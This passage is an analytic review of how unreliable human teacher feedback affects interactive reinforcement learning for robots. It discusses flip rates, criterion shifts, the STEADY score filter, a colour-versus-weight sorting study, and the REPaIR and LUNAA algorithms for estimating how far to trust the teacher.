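The 14% is an illustration, since it comes from an average over 45 people who probably did not all flip at the same rate. If 47% of the teachers pressed buttons at random and the rest never flipped, the average self-agreement would also be 76.3%, but the average flip rate would be nearly 24%. The same holds if every teacher is certain about half the clips and guesses on the others. So if flips are independent, the average rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 24%, depending on how unevenly the flips are spread across people and clips.

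Persistent errors do not lower self-agreement. Someone who presses "good" 200 times without watching has a self-agreement of 100%. The real error rate could therefore be well above what the formula gives. It could also be lower, because the formula treats every change of mind as a slip. A teacher who never slips but accepts 24 more clips in the second session than in the first has a self-agreement of 76%, and the formula would give her a flip rate of 14%.

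This matters for studies that use repeated items to decide whose feedback to keep. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025), which collected ratings of how robots move among people, asked five of its questions twice and discarded the responses of eight raters whose answers differed too much. The study also compared raters with each other, which can catch a person with unusual persistent errors. A filter based only on self-agreement removes people who slip or reconsider, but keeps people who consistently make the same errors. Five repeats are also very few, as the study acknowledges, whereas Yu and colleagues had 100 per person. In *FARPLS* (2024), where people compared pairs of robot trajectories, the consistency check used ten pairs, so a single changed answer moved a person's score by ten percentage points.

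### The second session was different

If teachers kept the same criteria and made only occasional errors, their average feedback should be nearly the same in both sessions. Yu and colleagues counted a person as having shifted if their average changed by more than 0.5 points on the scalar scale or by more than 0.05 for binary feedback. If "good" counts as 1 and "bad" as 0, a change of 0.05 is equivalent to five clips in a hundred switching from one rating to the other. By this measure, 74 of the 90 participants shifted.

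| Second session compared with the first | Binary (45 people) | Scalar (45 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average | 23 | 25 |
| Lower average | 10 | 16 |
| No shift beyond the threshold | 12 | 4 |
| Significantly different after correction | 15 | 27 |

Some of these shifts are due to chance. If a binary teacher flips 14% of her answers independently, her number of approvals would typically differ by about five between sessions, and roughly one such teacher in four would cross the threshold without changing her standard. Chance alone would therefore move about 12 of the 45 people across it, with as many expected to go down as up. In fact, 33 crossed it, and more than twice as many went up as down.

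Yu and colleagues also ran stricter significance tests, which compared each participant's first 100 judgements with the second 100 and corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, 15 of the 45 binary teachers and 27 of the 45 scalar teachers still gave significantly different feedback in the second session. A binary teacher who approved of about half the clips in one session would have had to approve of more than 20 more or fewer in the other to be among the 15.

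These counts are probably too low. The test compares the overall distribution of answers in each session without using the fact that clips 1 and 101 are the same, so it can't detect a change when a teacher approves of the same number of clips in both sessions but not the same ones. A test on matched pairs of clips would have been more sensitive. The higher count for scalar feedback doesn't show that people who give scores change their standards more often, because having eleven possible answers also makes a change of the same size easier to detect.

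The shifts contradict the constant flip rate behind the 14% estimate. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) describes the same kind of model for people who choose repeatedly between two options. If opinions stay fixed and errors occur at the same rate ε in either direction, changes from "good" to "bad" and from "bad" to "good" each have probability ε(1 − ε). At ε = 0.14 that is about 12 clips in each direction. But a teacher who approves of 20 more clips in the second session must have made 20 more changes from "bad" to "good" than from "good" to "bad". A single error rate and a fixed opinion of each clip therefore can't both describe what a third of the binary teachers did.

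### What could have changed

A changed standard is only one explanation for these shifts. Yu and colleagues suggest that feedback may have risen because the task was simple and people expected the robot to do well. Perhaps people lowered their expectations after watching the robot fail three times out of six, and became more forgiving. That would be a criterion shift, which also happens to people who label documents. P6 in the cup study described a shift in the opposite direction, becoming stricter as the robot improved, but here the robot did not improve.

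People may also become more generous simply by repeating the task of judging. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports that judges on a television dance competition gave higher ratings over 20 seasons, that professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again, and that readers rated randomly ordered short stories more highly over two weeks. The proposed reason is that practice makes judging easier, which makes the judgements more positive. If something similar happens within half an hour, many of the upward shifts would not come from a new idea of how a robot should press a button. This effect would not explain the 26 people whose averages went down.

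With scores, people also have to learn the scale. A teacher who gives the first decent movement an 8 has little room left for a better one, and she may use the numbers differently once she has seen the full range of what the robot does. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) addresses this by showing the teacher four trajectories she has already scored and letting her revise those scores while she considers a new one. This seems sensible, but the experiment tested whether the robot learned, not whether people became more consistent. In the button study, learning the scale may explain why only four scalar teachers stayed within the threshold, compared with 12 binary teachers. It can't be the whole explanation, because most of the binary teachers shifted too and they had no numbers to learn, though they still had to decide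 what counted as good enough.

Fatigue and inattention are harder to rule out. Someone who presses buttons at random agrees with herself less often, but her average should stay about the same. If she instead gets bored and starts pressing "good" by default, her average would rise, and we couldn't tell her from a teacher who has become more lenient. The sessions lasted about half an hour and included ten minutes of video. The remaining time allowed several seconds per clip for answering, but it also covered reading the instructions and any breaks, so it doesn't show that people were watching closely.

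Yu and colleagues accepted workers if earlier clients had approved at least 95% of their tasks and at least 50 tasks in total. They chose not to restrict the study to top-rated workers because they wanted to know how ordinary people give feedback. The approval filter does little to exclude careless workers. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, explain that researchers hardly ever reject anyone's work, so nearly everybody has a high approval rate. When asked what they would pay for a soda, 19% of participants in their sample with a 95% filter gave an implausible answer of more than 20 dollars, compared with 3% of workers approved by the vetting company CloudResearch. CloudResearch staff took part in that study, but Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical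 Turk (MTurk) data*, found much the same problem. In their data from 2024, fewer than one in five workers with a 95% approval rate passed all five attention checks, and these workers did hardly better than those recruited without a filter.

Nobody knows how many of the 90 participants were careless, and carelessness could distort self-agreement in either direction. If a fifth of the binary group had pressed buttons at random, the rest would have agreed with themselves about 83% of the time on average, which implies a flip rate of 9% instead of 14%. If some had pressed the same button throughout, the attentive participants would have agreed with themselves less often than the average suggests. However, neither kind of carelessness would produce the large shifts in the average unless people changed how they were being careless partway through.

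The design therefore rules out changes in the robot's behaviour, and it makes steady random pressing an unlikely cause of the large shifts. It cannot distinguish a changed standard from growing generosity, or either of these from boredom. Repeating clips within each session would have helped. Birnbaum's solution is to present the same choice twice within a block of trials and again in later blocks. In his hypothetical example, a person chooses A both times in each of the first eight blocks and B both times in each of the next 12. The totals show a 60 to 40 split, which might be mistaken for noise, but the person never contradicts themselves within a block. If the participants in the button study had contradicted themselves rarely within a session and often between sessions, slips would have been an unlikely explanation.

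The existing data could also help distinguish leniency from boredom. A teacher who becomes slightly more lenient should change her answers mainly on borderline clips, while a bored teacher should also start approving movements that clearly lead away from the button. Yu and colleagues can identify the borderline clips from the robot's reward, but they do not report whether the changes were concentrated there.

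### People also differed from each other

Everyone in a group judged the same clips in the same order, which allows comparisons between people as well as between sessions. On average, a binary teacher's feedback differed significantly from that of 58% of the others in the group, compared with 84% for a scalar teacher. Some people gave high scores to almost everything, while most spread their answers more evenly.

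The test again compares each person's overall spread of answers, so these percentages don't mean that people disagreed about which movements were good. Two teachers who rank the clips in the same order will differ significantly if one uses the scores 2 to 7 and the other 5 to 10. When Yu and colleagues compared the feedback with values from a fully trained policy, they found no significant difference between scalar and binary feedback, so the extra variety in the scores did not noticeably weaken their connection with the quality of the actions.

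Clear endpoints may reduce such differences. In a later study from the same laboratory, *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), one group scored a robot making tea and another estimated, from 0 to 100, how much of the task was complete. When the robot dropped the cup at the start, the progress estimates had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points between people, compared with 28.3 for the scores. The gap was smaller in the three other flawed performances, and in two of them it could be due to chance. People may agree more about progress partly because it has a more factual answer, so the study does not show that better labels would make quality scores more uniform.

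### How STEADY rescales the scores

Yu and colleagues designed a filter, STEADY ("Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics"), that turns each score into a positive or negative label with a weight. It sorts a teacher's scores into a high group and a low group and evaluates each new score by where it falls among that teacher's earlier ones.

STEADY first splits the teacher's first 20 scores into a high pile, for those above their average, and a low pile, for the rest. It then tries each new score in both piles and keeps it where it leaves the piles further apart. It measures this separation with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores in one pile would have to move to match the other. When the piles don't overlap, this is the difference between their averages.

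Suppose a generous teacher has a low pile of ten scores averaging 6 and a high pile of ten averaging 9, and she now gives a 7. Adding the 7 to the high pile would lower that pile's average to 8.82 and leave a gap of 2.82 between the two averages. Adding it to the low pile would raise that average to 6.09 and leave a gap of 2.91. The second gap is larger, so the 7 becomes a negative label. A rule that counted every score above 5 as praise would have labeled it positive.

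Next, STEADY works out a weight, which Yu and colleagues call the confidence degree. If the score lies on the far side of its pile's average, away from the other pile,

weight = 1 + (share of the pile between the two averages) + (share of the pile between its own average and the score)

If the score lies on the side facing the other pile, the formula becomes

weight = 1 − (share of the pile between the two averages) + (share of the pile between its own average and the score)

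If half of a pile's scores lie on each side of its average and none lie beyond the other pile's average, clear scores get weights from 1.5 to 2 and less clear ones get weights from 0.5 to 1. As Yu and colleagues printed it, the second formula gives a score close to the other pile more weight than one just short of its own pile's average. Changing the last plus sign to a minus would make the weight fall towards zero as a score became more ambiguous, which is presumably what they intended.

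Finally, if the new score lies within three standard deviations of both averages, STEADY moves the lowest score in the high pile to the low pile and the highest score in the low pile to the high pile, unless the new score is one of those two scores. This swap is meant to keep outliers from blurring the two piles. The learning algorithm then receives the label multiplied by the weight instead of the original score.

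To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER program on each person's feedback and ran each program ten times on the real robot. They compared STEADY with binary feedback and with three simpler treatments of the scores. One subtracted 5 from each score, another split the scores at 5, and the third compared each score with the average of a sliding window of 20 scores. Programs trained with STEADY earned an average of 4.22 points more per attempt than those trained on binary feedback. Their lead was 5.12 points over subtracting 5, 4.99 over splitting at 5, and 6.07 over the sliding window. All four differences were statistically significant. Pressing the button was worth 10 points, so the lead over binary feedback is equivalent to roughly four more successful presses in ten attempts.

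This is a sizeable improvement, but the experiment doesn't show which part of STEADY produced it. Splitting the scores at 5 and comparing them with a window both discard the size of the score. Subtracting 5 keeps the size but ignores that people use the scale differently. STEADY both adjusts to the teacher and adds weights, and no version in the comparison did only one of these. Yu and colleagues also developed and tested the filter on feedback from the same people. Without STEADY, the programs trained on scores did slightly worse on average than those trained on binary feedback.

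STEADY mainly corrects for differences between people and does little about a teacher who changes her standard. The piles keep all her earlier scores, so if she becomes more generous after 100 clips, the dividing line adjusts slowly. The sliding window drops old scores and should adjust faster, yet it did worst of all, probably because it treats a robot that is doing well the same way as a teacher who has become more generous. During a good attempt, every score may be high, but the window still labels the lower ones as negative.

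Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, use a much shorter window and a different kind of label. They worked with scores that 50 people gave while simulated players learned three games, and they assume that a person's standard stays constant for about five seconds. Within each window, their method turns the scores into preference comparisons, so a teacher becoming more generous overall does not affect which behaviour counts as better. Their evidence that standards drift is weaker than the button study's. They plotted behaviours by how similar they looked and found very different scores close together. Slips could also produce this pattern, as could differences in quality between behaviours that look alike.

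Their method treats two behaviours as equally good if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range, which would be half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. In the button study, people who scored an identical clip again changed their score by more than one point 42% of the time. People are probably more consistent over five seconds than over a quarter of an hour, but neither study measured the difference.

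## Teaching a robot to sort by a weight the teacher cannot see

*Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert, Kircher and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which the teachers, unlike the participants in the button study, could not see everything they needed to judge what they were watching. A robot arm had to sort light objects into box 1 and heavy ones into box 2. The robot could sense an object's weight when it lifted it, but nobody told the teachers that weight mattered. They could see only that some objects were orange and others blue, so colour was the obvious thing to sort by, although it had nothing to do with weight.

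Twenty people took part, 11 of whom had never interacted with a robot. They first taught the robot to finish a cocktail by adding lemon juice and sugar, a task they fully understood, and then taught it to sort.

### Good advice about the steps, unreliable advice about the box

In each attempt, the robot had to go to one object, pick it up, carry it to a box and drop it. Afterwards the teacher learned whether the box was correct, and the robot received a reward of +10 or −10.

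The teachers used a touchscreen in two modes. In suggestion mode, they saw the action the robot was about to take and could reject it or choose another. In rating mode, they could reject the action or let it happen and then rate it as good or bad. Both modes had an "I don't know" button. Everyone taught the robot for 20 attempts in one mode and then 20 in the other, with the order of the modes chosen at random.

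A teacher who thinks the objects should be sorted by colour still knows that the robot has to reach an object before it can pick it up. Her errors are clearly state-dependent, because her advice on these steps is good but her advice on which box to use is right only about half the time, by luck.

Whether a teacher's mistakes appear random or consistent depends on what the robot records about each situation. In this study, the state included the arm's position and the weight it was holding, but not the object's colour. Suppose a teacher sends every orange object to box 1 and every blue one to box 2. About half the heavy objects are orange, so when the robot is holding something heavy, she advises box 1 about half the time and box 2 the other half. She never breaks her rule, but her advice is effectively random given the recorded state, and Koert and colleagues simulated such teachers with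 random box choices. If the state had included colour, the same advice would have been a persistent error, because she would send every heavy orange object to the wrong box.

A single consistency parameter C can't describe this teacher. Suppose she is always right about the first two actions but right only half the time about the last two, because after choosing the wrong box she also tells the robot to drop the object there. She is right 75% of the time overall. If policy shaping used C = 0.75 and she suggested one box two more times than the other, it would give that box a probability of 0.90, even though her advice contains no information about which box is correct.

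A robot could still learn with an overall error rate of 25% if the errors were random. In the simulations in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), robots learned their tasks completely as long as less than half of the good-or-bad feedback was wrong. But this teacher's feedback on the choice of box is wrong half the time, which is at that limit.

Koert and colleagues didn't report how often people's advice was wrong. Scherf, Turan and Koert measured this in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), when they repeated the task with 28 people and coloured labels on the boxes. As intended, people were wrong more often about the box than about going to the object and grasping it.

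### How the robot weighs advice against its own experience

The robot in the 2020 study keeps two tables. The first, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward the robot will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. The robot updates these estimates from the rewards it receives. The second, A(s, a), records what the teacher seems to want. An action gains a point when the teacher suggests it and loses one when the teacher rejects it. A rating adds or subtracts a point for the action the robot has just taken. The robot can use this table to follow earlier advice when the teacher is silent.

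The robot's self-confidence β, as Koert and colleagues call it, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines which table the robot uses. It is unrelated to the β in the Bradley-Terry model.

with probability 1 − β: proposed action = argmaxₐ A(s, a)

with probability β: proposed action = argmaxₐ Q(s, a), apart from some random exploration

If all actions in a state have equal ratings in the teacher's table, the robot uses its own values. β is also the probability that the robot questions a suggestion that is inferior according to its own values, so with β at 0.4 it would question two in five such suggestions. It does this by displaying a message on the screen that names an alternative, with a question about whether that would be okay. The teacher can still insist on her original choice.

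Despite its name, β follows a schedule that Koert and colleagues set by hand and doesn't measure how much the robot has learned. They kept it at 0 for the first seven attempts and then raised it by 0.2 per attempt until it reached 1. They based the schedule on how long the robot usually took to learn a reasonable sorting policy, and they acknowledge that it doesn't represent actual confidence in that policy. The schedule made sense for this task because the robot has only advice to go on at first and can rely on its own experience later, a change that a constant setting can't reflect. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) tested fixed levels of "learner obedience" in simulation and found that giving the robot more advice slightly reduced its reward when the advice was poor.

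But the schedule is the same for every teacher and every state. A teacher who knew the correct rule would lose influence as fast as one who sorted by colour, and the robot stops relying on good advice about picking things up just when it stops relying on bad advice about boxes. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, and later Scherf and colleagues designed algorithms that learn how much to trust the teacher in each state.

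### Learning speed with and without a teacher

In simulation, the robot learned faster with advice that covered only the steps of the sorting task, and adding random advice about the boxes harmed its learning. With the rising β, the robot learned slightly faster than without any advice, even when the box advice was random. However, the simulated teachers accepted every objection.

When real teachers trained the robot, Koert and colleagues tested its policy after each attempt and counted the attempts the robot needed to reach a target. The table gives the medians.

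| Task and target | No human input | Suggestion mode | Rating mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocktail: 80% of the maximum reward | 111 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Sorting: the full reward | 16.5 | 12 | 11 |

In both tasks, robots learned significantly faster with a teacher (p < 0.001). The cocktail figures exclude three people whose robots never reached the target, one in suggestion mode and two in rating mode.

People sped up the cocktail task about twentyfold but saved only around a third of the attempts in sorting. At least part of this difference is due to the size of the tasks rather than to false beliefs about colour. The cocktail task has 648 states and the sorting task has 12, so a robot learning to sort has much less to explore and a teacher can save it less work.

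The results also can't show how much β helped real teachers, because everyone who taught sorting had the same β schedule. The schedule may have influenced the medians. While β is below 1, the robot sometimes follows the teacher's table, which may favour the wrong box. Under the published schedule, β reached 1 at about the twelfth attempt, close to both medians.

Koert and colleagues ran these tests in simulation, where no teacher could interfere. A person at the touchscreen could have overruled the robot and made it put objects in the wrong box even after it had learned the rule.

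### Giving up a false rule

The teachers could discover their mistake because they learned the outcome of every attempt. If box 1 is wrong for one orange object and right for the next, the rule can't be colour. Most teachers had noticed by about the tenth attempt that the rule wasn't obvious.

They also gave less advice about the boxes after that. The median number of inputs on which box to choose fell from 29 in the first round to 21 in the second (p = 0.052), and the median number of "I don't know" answers about the box rose from 5 to 11.5 (p = 0.141). Neither change is statistically significant, though the first comes close. The test for "I don't know" answers had little usable data because nine of the 20 people gave the same number in both rounds.

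These are counts of inputs rather than errors, so they don't show whether the remaining advice was any better. They suggest that some people became more reluctant to advise on something they didn't understand, but tiredness or growing trust in the robot could also have reduced the number of inputs. Koert and colleagues saw other people notice that they didn't understand the sorting and carry on as before, so realizing that a rule is false doesn't always stop the bad advice.

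Response times in the study by Scherf and colleagues support the idea that learning the outcome undermines a false belief. When people didn't find out whether the objects were in the right box, they chose a box slightly faster than they gave other advice (a median of 1.60 seconds compared with 1.81), as if they had no doubts about the colour rule. When they did find out, they took longer to choose a box than to give other advice. The difference in medians is small, but it is hard to see why the order would reverse if box choices were simply easier or harder than the other steps.

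A teacher who drops the colour rule can stop making a whole class of mistakes at once, which would be unlikely if her errors were independent noise. Her error rate, measured against a reference policy, would change partway through, much as it does after a criterion shift. But her criterion is still to get the objects into the right boxes; she was only mistaken about which boxes those were. An algorithm that discounts old feedback would help in either case, as long as she doesn't replace colour with another wrong guess.

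### When the robot objected

Only eight of the 20 people accepted all of the robot's objections and suggestions. Six refused more than 60% of them, including one person who refused them all. Some of the others refused once or twice to see whether the robot would have been right, and then began to trust it.

β rose whether or not the robot had learned anything, so an objection didn't guarantee that the robot had a better idea, and participants who refused were not necessarily being stubborn. As β increased, the robot also began to explore actions it had not tried before, which could look random to the person watching. The message on the screen gave no reasons, and participants wrote that they would have liked an explanation, or a way to ask whether the robot could see colours or knew the weights. One called themselves and the robot "a real team now", while another felt that the robot wanted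 to force its opinion on them.

An explanation that mentioned weight might have corrected the false belief directly, but Koert and colleagues did not test one. *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* (2022) tested diagrams showing how a simulated robot's behaviour departs from a person's advice. When the advice was to stay upright but the robot had learned to favour bent postures, 85% of the 20 participants could tell this from the diagram. The study tested whether people recognized the departure, not whether they accepted it.

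### A teacher who marked correct actions as bad

People who know the task can still give feedback that the robot can't use. In the cocktail task, most people in rating mode rejected the robot's proposals until it made the right one, which they praised. Subject 3 also rejected wrong proposals, but if the first proposal was wrong, they rated the correct action as bad when the robot later took it. The robot learned poorly from Subject 3's feedback.

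This does so much damage because of the update rule for the teacher's table. Suppose the robot can choose between three actions, two wrong and one right, and all start at 0. It proposes the first wrong action, which subject 3 rejects, and then takes the right one, which gets a "bad". Both are now at −1. The next time the robot is in this state, it proposes the second wrong action, because that one is still at 0. Subject 3 rejects it, so all three are now at −1. If the robot then takes the right action and gets another "bad", that action drops to −2 and ranks below both wrong ones.

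Subject 3's feedback was wrong each time when judged against a correct policy, but it followed a rule. A program that knew the rule could have interpreted "bad" as a comment on the robot's first guess. Other participants also rated things other than the choice of action, such as how well the robot grasped an object or how long it took to suggest the right step.

### Why the robot needed a true reward

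The cocktail robot also received a reward for success, but Koert and colleagues had switched self-confidence off for that task. If that kept β at 0, the robot's own values could affect its choice only when actions were tied in the teacher's table. In the sorting task, the rising β let the robot act on what it had learned from the outcomes. Even bad advice was useful there, because if the teacher sent a heavy object to box 1 and the robot received −10, only one other box was left.

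A reward learner lacks this safeguard because it has only the teacher's feedback. If it recorded weight but not colour, it would receive contradictory feedback about the boxes and learn no rule. If it recorded colour, it would probably learn to sort by colour, and the teacher would approve.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses learning from people who see only part of what happens, whereas standard methods implicitly assume that people see everything. The paper proves that even if the learner has an exact model of how people judge what they can see, different reward functions may lead to identical feedback, and no amount of that feedback can distinguish between them. Accounting for people's limited view did improve results in a proof-of-concept experiment. A sorting robot with an exact model of its teacher's judgments could learn to ignore her advice about boxes, but it still wouldn't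 find out from her where the heavy objects go.

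## Estimating where feedback is wrong: REPaIR and LUNAA

Two algorithms estimate how much to trust a teacher separately for each situation, which suits teachers like the colour sorters, whose advice is good on some steps and useless on others. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues published REPaIR ("Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources") for evaluative feedback in 2020, and Scherf and colleagues adapted its main idea to action advice in LUNAA ("learning from unreliable action advice") in 2022. Both compare the teacher's input with the rewards the robot later collects.

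### How REPaIR decides whether to believe a judgement

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues distinguish the correct feedback F*(s, a), which would lead the robot to the best policy for its reward, from the feedback F(s, a) that the teacher actually gives. A corruption function Γ connects the two:

F(s, a) = Γ(F*(s, a))

In policy shaping, Γ is in effect random with the same probabilities for every state and action, whereas in REPaIR it can depend on both. For example, a teacher who doesn't know a robot arm's joint limits may praise a short path that leads into positions the arm can't reach, even though her feedback on other movements is fine.

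REPaIR estimates how to undo Γ. The robot needs a correct reward as a second signal for this, which can be as simple as a large bonus at the goal and a small penalty for each step. Such a reward is easy to write, but the robot learns slowly from it, so a teacher who comments on every action can still save the robot a lot of time.

After each episode (one attempt at the task), the robot adds up its reward. For every action it took, it stores B, the best total from any episode so far in which it took that action in that state and received that judgement. It then rescales B to run from 0 to 1:

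b = (B − lowest B) / (highest B − lowest B)

trust in praise = b

trust in criticism = 1 − b

The robot keeps the judgement if the trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if the trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it if the trust is in between.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues simulated a task in which a robot has to put four objects in bin 1 and two in bin 2, and then end the task. The robot earns 100 points for ending correctly, loses 10 for ending too early or with the wrong contents, and loses 1 for every other action. The quickest solution takes six placements and earns 94 points. Suppose the lowest B so far is −56 and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.85.

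| Judgement | B | b | Trust | What REPaIR does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" for ending with the bins filled correctly | 94 | 1.00 | 0.00 | reverses it, rightly |
| "Good" for ending with one object missing | −15 | 0.27 | 0.27 | discards it, rightly |
| "Bad" for putting a fifth object in bin 1 | 92 | 0.99 | 0.01 | reverses it, wrongly |

The last judgement was correct. But in one episode the robot took the fifth object out again and finished the task, so the mistake lowered the score by only two points. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues correctly reason that an action can't be catastrophic if it occurs in one of the best episodes, but a harmless waste of time can occur there too. The score is therefore much better at identifying catastrophic actions than ones that only waste time.

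It also takes time to become useful. Until the robot has reached the goal at least once, b only ranks failures against each other, and by the time the robot reaches the goal reliably, it hardly needs the teacher. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues similarly point out that the robot could check Γ directly only after learning the task, when correcting the feedback would no longer matter.

### Simulated teachers who are wrong in some states

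For their main test, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues simulated teachers who gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of the states and wrong feedback in the rest. They deliberately broke the assumption of independent noise by making the errors persistent and state-dependent.

The researchers added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two versions of TAMER that also learn from a reward. TAMER-P chooses the action with the highest predicted approval with probability p and otherwise relies on the robot's own learning. TAMER-W adds the predicted approval, multiplied by a weight w, to the robot's own value for each action. All three learners have a setting for how much to trust the teacher (C, p or w). With REPaIR, they set it to 0.8. Without REPaIR, they tried ten settings from very low to very high, since a designer won't usually know how good the teacher is. In each cell below, the first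 number is how many of the ten settings without REPaIR did significantly worse than the version with it, and the second is how many did significantly better.

| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
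| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues conclude that REPaIR matches or improves a learner's expected performance when nobody knows the quality of the feedback. That seems fair as an average over all ten settings, but few designers would choose some of them for a human teacher. At C = 0.01, for instance, policy shaping treats almost every label as meaning its opposite.

REPaIR outperformed the most settings when the feedback was wrong in most states. But the researchers report a significant advantage over a robot with no teacher only when the feedback was correct in at least 60% of states, or 80% for TAMER-P. With less accurate teachers, a designer could apparently have done about as well by ignoring their feedback. The workers in the study by Wang and colleagues gave wrong signals about a third of the time, which would put them roughly between the 60% and 80% rows.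 In that range, REPaIR had a modest advantage with policy shaping and none with TAMER-P.

When all the feedback was correct, adding REPaIR to TAMER did more harm than good. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues explain that a learner that fully trusts perfect feedback can take full advantage of it. REPaIR also tended to reverse or discard correct criticism of detours, which probably contributed.

REPaIR also needs tuning, because its thresholds depend on the task and the learner. The robot kept judgements with a trust of at least 0.35 when it used policy shaping, and at least 0.95 when it used TAMER-W. But unlike C, these thresholds don't have to match the particular teacher.

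### A camera as the teacher

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also ran REPaIR on a real robot arm, but the feedback came from an object detector using a camera. The arm moved its gripper on a four-by-four grid above a table and had to grasp a cup. The detector gave positive feedback when the gripper moved closer to the cup and negative feedback otherwise. The gripper completely hid the cup from the camera in a quarter of the states and partly hid it in another eighth. In those states, the detector often gave negative feedback to movements in the right direction. The reward was more dependable because the robot could detect a missed grasp when its fingers closed all the way.

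Over 40 episodes, the average area under the learning curve was 1,788 for policy shaping with REPaIR, 1,680 with C at 0.8 and 1,027 with C at 0.2. With only five runs of each version, these differences were not significant (p = 0.44). The test shows that a physical robot can learn with REPaIR, but not that REPaIR helps. A blocked camera also causes simpler mistakes than people make when they get tired, hold a false theory about the task or change their minds.

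### LUNAA's three warning signs

LUNAA looks for three signs that advice may be unreliable. The first is inconsistency. The robot remembers up to ten pieces of advice for each state and computes

consistency = max(0, (share of advice for this action − 0.5) / 0.5)

If the teacher recommended the same action ten times out of ten, the consistency is 1. Eight out of ten gives 0.6, and five out of ten gives 0. A teacher who sorts by colour would score close to 0 on the choice of box if the robot doesn't record colour, and 1 if it does. A teacher who knows two equally good actions and recommends each half the time would also score 0.

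The second sign of bad advice is low reward. Scherf and colleagues measure this with a score from REPaIR that they call retrospective optimality. The score is the highest total reward of any episode in which the teacher gave that advice, rescaled to between 0 and 1. It can help identify bad advice only once the robot has found something better.

The third sign is behaviour that suggests the teacher is in doubt. LUNAA gives the teacher's response time a score between 0 and 1, with slower responses scoring lower. It also scores facial movement, which software measures from video, and more movement scores lower. It then combines the two scores into one. Unlike consistency and reward, the combined score could flag bad advice the first time the teacher gives it.

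The trust in a piece of advice is the lowest of the three values:

trust = min(consistency, retrospective optimality, behavioural certainty)

Suppose the teacher has recommended box 1 in six cases out of ten, so that consistency is 0.2, while the other two values are 0.9. Trust is the lowest of the three values, 0.2, so the robot rejects the advice 80% of the time and follows its own policy. This rule is cautious because one low value is enough to discredit advice, but a teacher who is always right but slow also loses influence. Later in training, the robot can reject even trusted advice, because LUNAA sets a minimum probability of rejection using a self-confidence schedule like the one in the earlier sorting study.

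### One bad state in a grid

Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA in a simulated four-by-five grid with a goal worth 100 points and fires that subtracted 100. For the first 20 episodes, a simulated teacher gave correct advice everywhere except in one state. They compared LUNAA with the self-confidence schedule alone, which lowers trust at the same rate in every state, and with a robot that received no advice.

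In one version, the teacher picked at random among the three wrong directions whenever the robot reached the bad state. LUNAA, using only consistency and reward, learned significantly faster than both alternatives. In another version, the teacher always gave the same wrong direction, "up", in that state. LUNAA was not significantly faster than the schedule (p = 0.605), and both were significantly slower than learning without a teacher, because the repeated error outweighed the teacher's good advice in every other state.

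Consistency can't detect this error. The reward measure could have detected it, but perhaps, like REPaIR, it takes off only a few points for a step in the wrong direction if the robot later reaches the goal.

When Scherf and colleagues added simulated behavioural cues, LUNAA was significantly faster than all the alternatives, even with consistently wrong advice. But these cues were very informative. The certainty score was between 0.8 and 1 for correct advice and between 0 and 0.2 for wrong advice, and it was misleading only 5% of the time. When they made the score less accurate, LUNAA still beat learning alone if the teacher seemed unsure about half of her correct advice, but it did worse than learning alone if she seemed sure about half of her wrong advice.

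### What 28 people's hesitation revealed

To see whether people give such cues, Scherf and colleagues had 28 people advise a robot arm. Sixteen of them had encountered a robot at most once before. In the first two rounds, participants faced the misleading colours described earlier. They found out in only one of these rounds whether the objects ended up in the right box.

In the last round, participants knew that the robot should sort objects by weight into boxes for light, medium and heavy ones, but nobody told them the weight limits. They practised on objects filled with feathers or with stones. Each of the next three runs included four of these objects and two new ones, such as a container filled with screws or with a mixture of stones and feathers. The researchers chose the limits so that people's first guesses about the new objects could be wrong.

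As in the colour rounds, a larger share of people's advice was wrong about the boxes than about the other steps. Scherf and colleagues plot these shares but do not give the figures in the text. The pattern supports state-dependent trust, although the researchers designed the tasks to produce this pattern.

People took longer to choose a box for an unfamiliar object (a median of 2.56 seconds) than for a familiar one (1.17 seconds) or to give advice about other steps (1.27 seconds). Facial movement was less useful. The software couldn't measure it well in seven bearded participants, and in the others it was slightly greater for unfamiliar objects, but not enough to separate certain from uncertain advice.

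Even when people hesitated over unfamiliar objects, LUNAA's certainty scores stayed high. The score based on response time had a median of 0.83, and the average of the response-time and facial scores had a median of 0.90. If the other two values are high and the self-confidence schedule is still at zero, the robot would follow such advice nine times out of ten. In the grid simulation, by contrast, wrong advice had a certainty score of at most 0.2, apart from the 5% of misleading cases. The cues' success in simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well they would work with real people.

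The comparison is also between familiar and unfamiliar objects, not between right and wrong advice. In the round without outcomes, people quickly chose boxes by colour, so a robot that relied on response times would have trusted that false rule.

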